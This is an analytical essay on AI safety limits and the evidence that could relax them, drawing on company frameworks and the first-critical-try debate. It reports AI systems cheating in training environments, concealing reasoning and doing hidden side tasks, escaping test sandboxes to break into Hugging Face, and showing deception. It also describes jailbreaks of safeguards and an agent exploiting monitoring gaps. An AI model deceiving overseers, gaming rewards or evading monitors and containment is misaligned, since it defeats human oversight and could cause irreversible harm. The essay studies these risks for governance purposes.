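Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach for the most extreme danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work on AI strong enough to do so. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. If the methods fail the first time, nobody is left to learn from the failure. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the argument without assuming the problem is unusually hard. Inventors of steam-powered vehicles could learn from steam pumps, but they could not learn about brakes that way, and a missing brake could kill only the driver.

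In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that having to succeed the first time is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough. And developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for instance by catching a model in a failed attempt to take control. The dispute is therefore about whether experience with weaker models resembles the critical case closely enough, which is a question about *w*.

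Carlsmith thinks it especially doubtful that experience with one AI model informs the next if the AI is working against the people who study it. A model that wanted power might behave well until it could take it, whereas an aircraft engine runs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and at carrying out side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It found no sign that Mythos 5.1 was following a long-term plan to deceive it, but that finding becomes weaker evidence as models get better at hiding such plans.

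Anthropic's training of Mythos 5.1 is a small, harmless example of the problem. Before using a training environment, the company has AI models look for ways to cheat in it. Older models had checked many of the computer-use environments and missed ways to cheat that Mythos 5.1 later found. When the company audited all of these environments, about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to do it. A weaker model's failure to find a way to cheat was therefore little evidence that a stronger model would also fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this. But Anthropic also found that weaker models caught more of the flaws when given much more computing time and better instructions, so the earlier checks were poor evidence partly because they had been superficial. Because the mistakes were not fatal, the company could remove the flawed environments from later training.

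In June, METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully automate long research projects, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, METR again relied partly on what it knew about earlier models, along with Anthropic's own scores and answers. Inferring the next model's abilities from a trend is one way to apply experience with earlier models. It works while progress is smooth but would fail if abilities jumped suddenly, which is the case that matters most here.

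The argument about a first try implies only that a clean record with weaker models should lower the estimated risk less than a clean record would for a car or a reactor. It does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI might take over but argues that the case for a probability above 98 percent is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The first-try argument can be sound even if that figure is far too high.

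How well the argument fits also depends on how control might be lost. Carlsmith distinguishes the case in which one AI could take over alone from cases in which several AIs would have to act, either together or separately at about the same time. If two AI agents escaped and gathered power six months apart, to use his example, people could stop the first and prepare for the second. But at the recent pace of releases, the second agent could be two model generations newer, and the lessons from stopping the first would have to apply to it.

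Carlsmith would rather avoid the critical try than depend on passing it. He suggests keeping power spread widely enough, and defences strong enough, that no single AI could take over if it tried. This would cap the damage, as a limit on stored gas does at a chemical plant. He thinks preventing takeover in this way may be achievable for a single AI but much harder for a group of AIs, since people would probably need some powerful AIs to restrain the others.

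## Provisional limits for AI and the evidence that could relax them

AI companies set several provisional limits on their models before anyone knew whether the limits were necessary. The companies have since loosened some and tightened others, mostly for reasons other than the models' operating records.

### Three limits set before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. But its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well below a danger threshold, and it could not show this for Opus 4.

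The restrictions are narrow. Separate AI systems called classifiers read requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than a hundred security controls protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

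Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving them. Anthropic's newer models are much more capable, so proof that Opus 4 had been harmless would now change very little.

Anthropic has relaxed another part of the policy. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it made the change because careless developers will set the pace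 if careful ones stop. That may be true, but the same argument would apply if the models were more dangerous than Anthropic had expected.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and each calls for stronger safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, the company was assuming that new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025).

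OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the Critical level on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, 25 days after tightening these controls, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had convinced it that Astra was at the Critical level.

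The same tests could have shown that Astra was less capable than feared, and OpenAI could then have relaxed the controls. But its framework specifies no amount of operation without incidents that would lower a model's level. It does allow OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that reason is again unrelated to the model's own safety.

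The third limit is to release one model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's version of the same model for approved users. When the first such pair came out in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos, which Anthropic had tied to whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Anthropic expected to keep Fable 5's restrictions on risky cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), until it had better ways to limit access to trustworthy people. The evidence that would loosen these limits is therefore mostly about whether users can be trusted and how well the safeguards work.

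| Date in 2026 | Change | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users | US export controls, after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns, with a classifier that also blocks more harmless coding requests | The government lifts the controls after joint work on the safeguards |
| August 7 | Fable 5 passes about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model | A more precise classifier |
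| August 21 | Mythos 5 becomes available inside a security product | An effort to help more defenders |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws but not write exploits for them | A more precise classifier and a narrower list of blocked tasks |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to find, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a discovery. The suspension was a very strong reaction to a failure that was probably minor, though the government could not have known it was minor from the number of failures alone.

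The August change shows how a company can relax a restriction without accepting more risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the first classifier blocked almost every biology question because the company could not yet precisely separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. After experts helped it describe the harmless uses in detail, Anthropic retrained the classifier and checked that dangerous requests still triggered it. Better knowledge had made part of the safety margin unnecessary, much as experiments did for the NRC's rule on emergency cooling. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another kind of relaxation, which lets more people use the model for an approved purpose.

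### The EU's rule for similar models

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most capable models to define when each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this with tiers of measurable capability, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk, but the Code does not set a number or require one.

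The criteria must include the safety margin described earlier. The Code tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been when they set the size of this margin. A developer could compare its past estimates of its models' abilities with what users and outside testers later got the models to do. If nine out of ten estimates were too low by 30 percent or less, a 30 percent margin would have covered those nine. Toxicologists can test their safety factor for missing data in a similar way. The comparison works only for abilities that someone later measured.

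The Code also lightens some duties, such as finding independent outside evaluators, which the developer can skip if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been assessed and found acceptable, and the developer must know it well. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. It also must not have any known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

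This is a form of carry-over, but it carries over an assessment rather than a record of use. The Code sets no minimum period of operation for a reference model, so a model that had been on sale for a month could serve as one. A mistake in the reference model's assessment would then carry over to every model that a developer compared with it.

Companies usually release a new flagship model because it scores higher than the last, so flagships will seldom qualify under the rule. It is mainly useful for smaller and cheaper models, where the case for carry-over is strongest. Anthropic's practice is more permissive, because under its system of tiers a model can become considerably more capable without facing any new restriction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology but fell short of the next risk tier, so Anthropic kept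 the same safeguards.

Benchmarks are also better at comparing models' capabilities than their tendencies, so they could miss a change like the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. When the potential harm is catastrophic, early use cannot establish whether the new model is no worse than its reference model. Outside evaluators might have found the problem, but the Code does not require them in this case.

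### Numbers for an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues recommended that, when risk estimates are poor, companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. For example, a company might decide that its model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. It would then work out which abilities could add that much risk and test for them. If risk estimates became more reliable, the company could use them more directly to make decisions.

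Capability thresholds are useful because testers can measure an ability much more easily than the probability of an attack. But setting a threshold still requires an estimate of how much risk a given ability adds, and an error in that estimate makes the threshold wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, adds a second set of thresholds, for safeguards. If a model reaches a given level of ability, its safeguards must reach a level that keeps the risk within the tolerance. Developers can then see when a gain in ability means the existing safeguards are no longer sufficient.

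The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI. He calls this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test because the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own estimate for AI is about 90 percent. If a regulator adopted Compton's figure as a limit on the mean estimate and gave Tegmark's estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, the mean would be at least 0.9 percent, or 27,000 times the limit. When estimates differ this much, a strict limit on the mean is in effect a ban, while a limit on the median could be met no matter how high the minority estimates were.

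The companies' newest proposals avoid the problem by not setting a numerical limit. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause various catastrophes, because Anthropic thinks a fixed list of controls would be too rigid. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding shared limits on capability, which would change as confidence in safety improved. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), its proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. That leaves room to learn, but nobody can yet say which result would stop a developer.

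### Too much confidence or too much caution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks such frameworks are far too lenient. MIRI researchers made this criticism in a 2025 article, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A plan to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold works only if the developer has thought of the important dangers, can detect them in time and knows how to build safeguards that work. If any of these conditions isn't met, the model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

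Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. It decided to report on the risk of sabotage for all its more capable future models, even those that had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as a goal, and says that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

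Both companies have treated uncertain cases as dangerous. This addresses the worry about missed thresholds but not the worry about unknown dangers, since nobody sets a threshold for a danger they have not imagined. MIRI's argument would justify stopping until someone can make a convincing positive case for safety. But if that case depends on experience with systems that developers are barred from building, the limit could never relax.

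The opposing view is that strict limits set without evidence do large and immediate harm. In its August announcement, Anthropic concedes that Fable could not yet be used for professional biology or drug development, and that its first classifier had interfered with ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The company argues that releasing the model with a crude filter was still better than holding it back for weeks or months while engineers refined the filter. Although Anthropic earns money from the release and its estimate of the benefits is not independent, blocking a patient's question about a blood test clearly does nothing for safety.

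Strict limits can also slow learning. If a filter blocks all biology, the company learns which harmless requests it is blocking, but very little about how biologists would use the model or what mistakes the model would make in their work. This favours giving some vetted biologists access over a complete ban or general release. It is a weaker argument for loosening protections against catastrophe, because a year of useful drug research provides little evidence about the risk from someone who wants to build a weapon.

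### A relaxing rule for misuse

The FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport as their engine shutdown rates fell. A similar rule for AI would need an event to count, a minimum amount of exposure, and a threshold for each step of wider use. It would also need independent reports, a way to treat new models, and a trigger for returning to the previous step.

Take the hazard that someone uses a model to shut down a national power grid. The precursor could be a serious jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards and obtains dangerous help. Suppose that *A* people a year make a determined attempt, that each has a chance *j* of getting past the safeguards, and that someone who does has a chance *s* of causing the disaster with the model's help. The expected number of disasters a year is then

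*A* × *j* × *s*

In a hypothetical version of the rule, society tolerates one such disaster in 1,000 years, and *s* is one in 100. Wider access brings more attackers, so each step requires stronger safeguards. By the rule of three, testers can show that the safeguards are strong enough if a certain number of independent attacks all fail.

| Who can use the model | Attackers a year (*A*) | Highest acceptable *j* | Failed test attacks needed |
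|---|---|---|---|
| A few vetted organisations | 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Several thousand verified users | 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Everyone | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Anthropic says that testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If a serious attempt takes 40 hours, 4,000 hours amounts to 100 attempts, which would be enough for the first step but not the second.

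The third step is difficult at the current pace of releases. If each test attack takes a team one week, completing 3,000 in the 72 days that pass on average between Mythos models would require nearly 300 full-time teams. Automated attackers could make many more attempts but might all miss the same weakness.

Two independent layers of defence would reduce the amount of testing needed. If a classifier and a separate check on suspicious accounts each miss one attack in 32, both miss about one in 1,000, and testers need only about 95 failed attacks on each. But as with aircraft engines, a shared cause can make both layers fail. An attacker who disguises a request as ordinary security work, for example, may get past both. If a tenth of the attacks that deceive the classifier also deceive the account check, both miss about one in 320, which is about three times the limit.

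For new models, a regulator could treat *j* and *s* separately. The classifier is a separate system, so if the company keeps it unchanged, part of its record can carry over to the next model. The new model's abilities determine what an attacker could do after getting past the classifier, so testers would have to measure *s* again for each model. If *s* rises from one in 100 to one in 10, the same safeguards allow ten times as much risk, and general release would need 30,000 failed attacks.

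The count also needs a severity scale, so that the rule doesn't treat a harmless jailbreak like one that opens the way to many serious attacks. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a five-level scale based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Because existing tools improve, the same jailbreak can score lower over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell software flaw is severe in 2021, when no other tool can find it, and scores zero today. That is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but in a rule for relaxing limits, the count of serious failures could fall simply because dangerous tools had become common. A regulator could also score each failure against a fixed baseline.

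An independent body would have to receive the reports, because a company that gains wider access by having few serious failures has a reason to classify failures as minor. Outside researchers found the June bypass of Fable 5, and many others submit the bypasses they find to a reward programme that Anthropic runs. Under a simple rule, one confirmed failure at the highest level could return the model to the previous step until testers had attacked the corrected safeguards again, and several lesser failures in three months could start an investigation.

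The June suspension shows that a company can take a model it hosts offline within a day, but this does not recover knowledge an attacker has already obtained, or weights that have been stolen or published. The test attackers may also be a poor sample of future ones, as Gray Swan's improved attacker showed, so test results should expire, perhaps after a few months. The largest gap is that *A* and *s* are guesses. If there are ten times as many attackers as assumed, every entry in the last column should be ten times as high, and a clean record of test attacks would not reveal the mistake.

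### A relaxing rule for loss of control

The second hazard is that AI agents working inside a company could escape its control and gain enough computing power and money that nobody could stop them. The precursor could be a boundary crossing, in which an agent enters a system it has no permission to use.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the event is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this, but it shows that the outer barriers could fail.

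Exposure builds up quickly. If the first step allowed at most one crossing per million hours of agent work, the rule of three would require 3 million hours without a crossing, which ten thousand agents running continuously would accumulate in 12.5 days. Three such steps would take about half of the 72 days between models, so each new model could start again from the first step, regardless of its predecessor's clean record. Its predecessor's crossings should still count against it until the company shows that their causes have been removed, since faults seem to carry over between models more reliably than good behaviour.

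A crossing does much less harm if someone notices it in time. Testers can stage crossings to measure how often the monitors catch them. If the monitors catch all 300 staged crossings, they probably miss fewer than one in 100. Ten thousand agents work about 88 million hours a year. At one crossing per million hours, they would make up to 88 crossings a year, and monitors that missed one in 100 would miss nearly one of those.

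This multiplication assumes that agents cross boundaries whether or not anyone is watching. An agent trying to escape would wait for a gap in the monitoring. If a tenth of the crossings happened in such gaps, the number missed would rise from about one a year to nine or ten. Staged crossings would not reveal this unless they imitated an agent that had found the gap, and a more capable model may find gaps that the testers don't know about.

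OpenAI already has something like a trigger for tightening limits. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that look for unauthorised access and similar behaviour, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused certain runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and restored them one at a time as they met stricter requirements.

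Independent reporting would be harder than in aviation, because most of this exposure takes place inside the company that makes the model. Airline passengers notice an unplanned landing, but outsiders may never learn of a crossing that stays within a developer's network. The EU's Code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including a model's escape with its own weights. This duty would not cover most less serious crossings, which would also have to be counted to calculate the rate for the rule. An outside auditor could check the company's logs and choose when to stage crossings.

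The rule fails at the last step, the chance that an unnoticed crossing leads to a permanent loss of control. Minor crossings can't be used to estimate that chance, because it depends on whether the model would exploit the opportunity and is capable enough to succeed. As evidence against a hidden aim shared by every copy, 3 million incident-free hours count as little more than one trial. The record also starts again with each new generation of models, when the stakes are higher.

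A regulator could still use the rule to decide which files and tools agents may use in ordinary work, where a crossing can be reversed, but the same record would not justify removing the barriers that keep crossings reversible. That would take other evidence, such as proof that the agents lack the necessary abilities, or a reliable inspection of their aims. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, but did not say how much would be enough.
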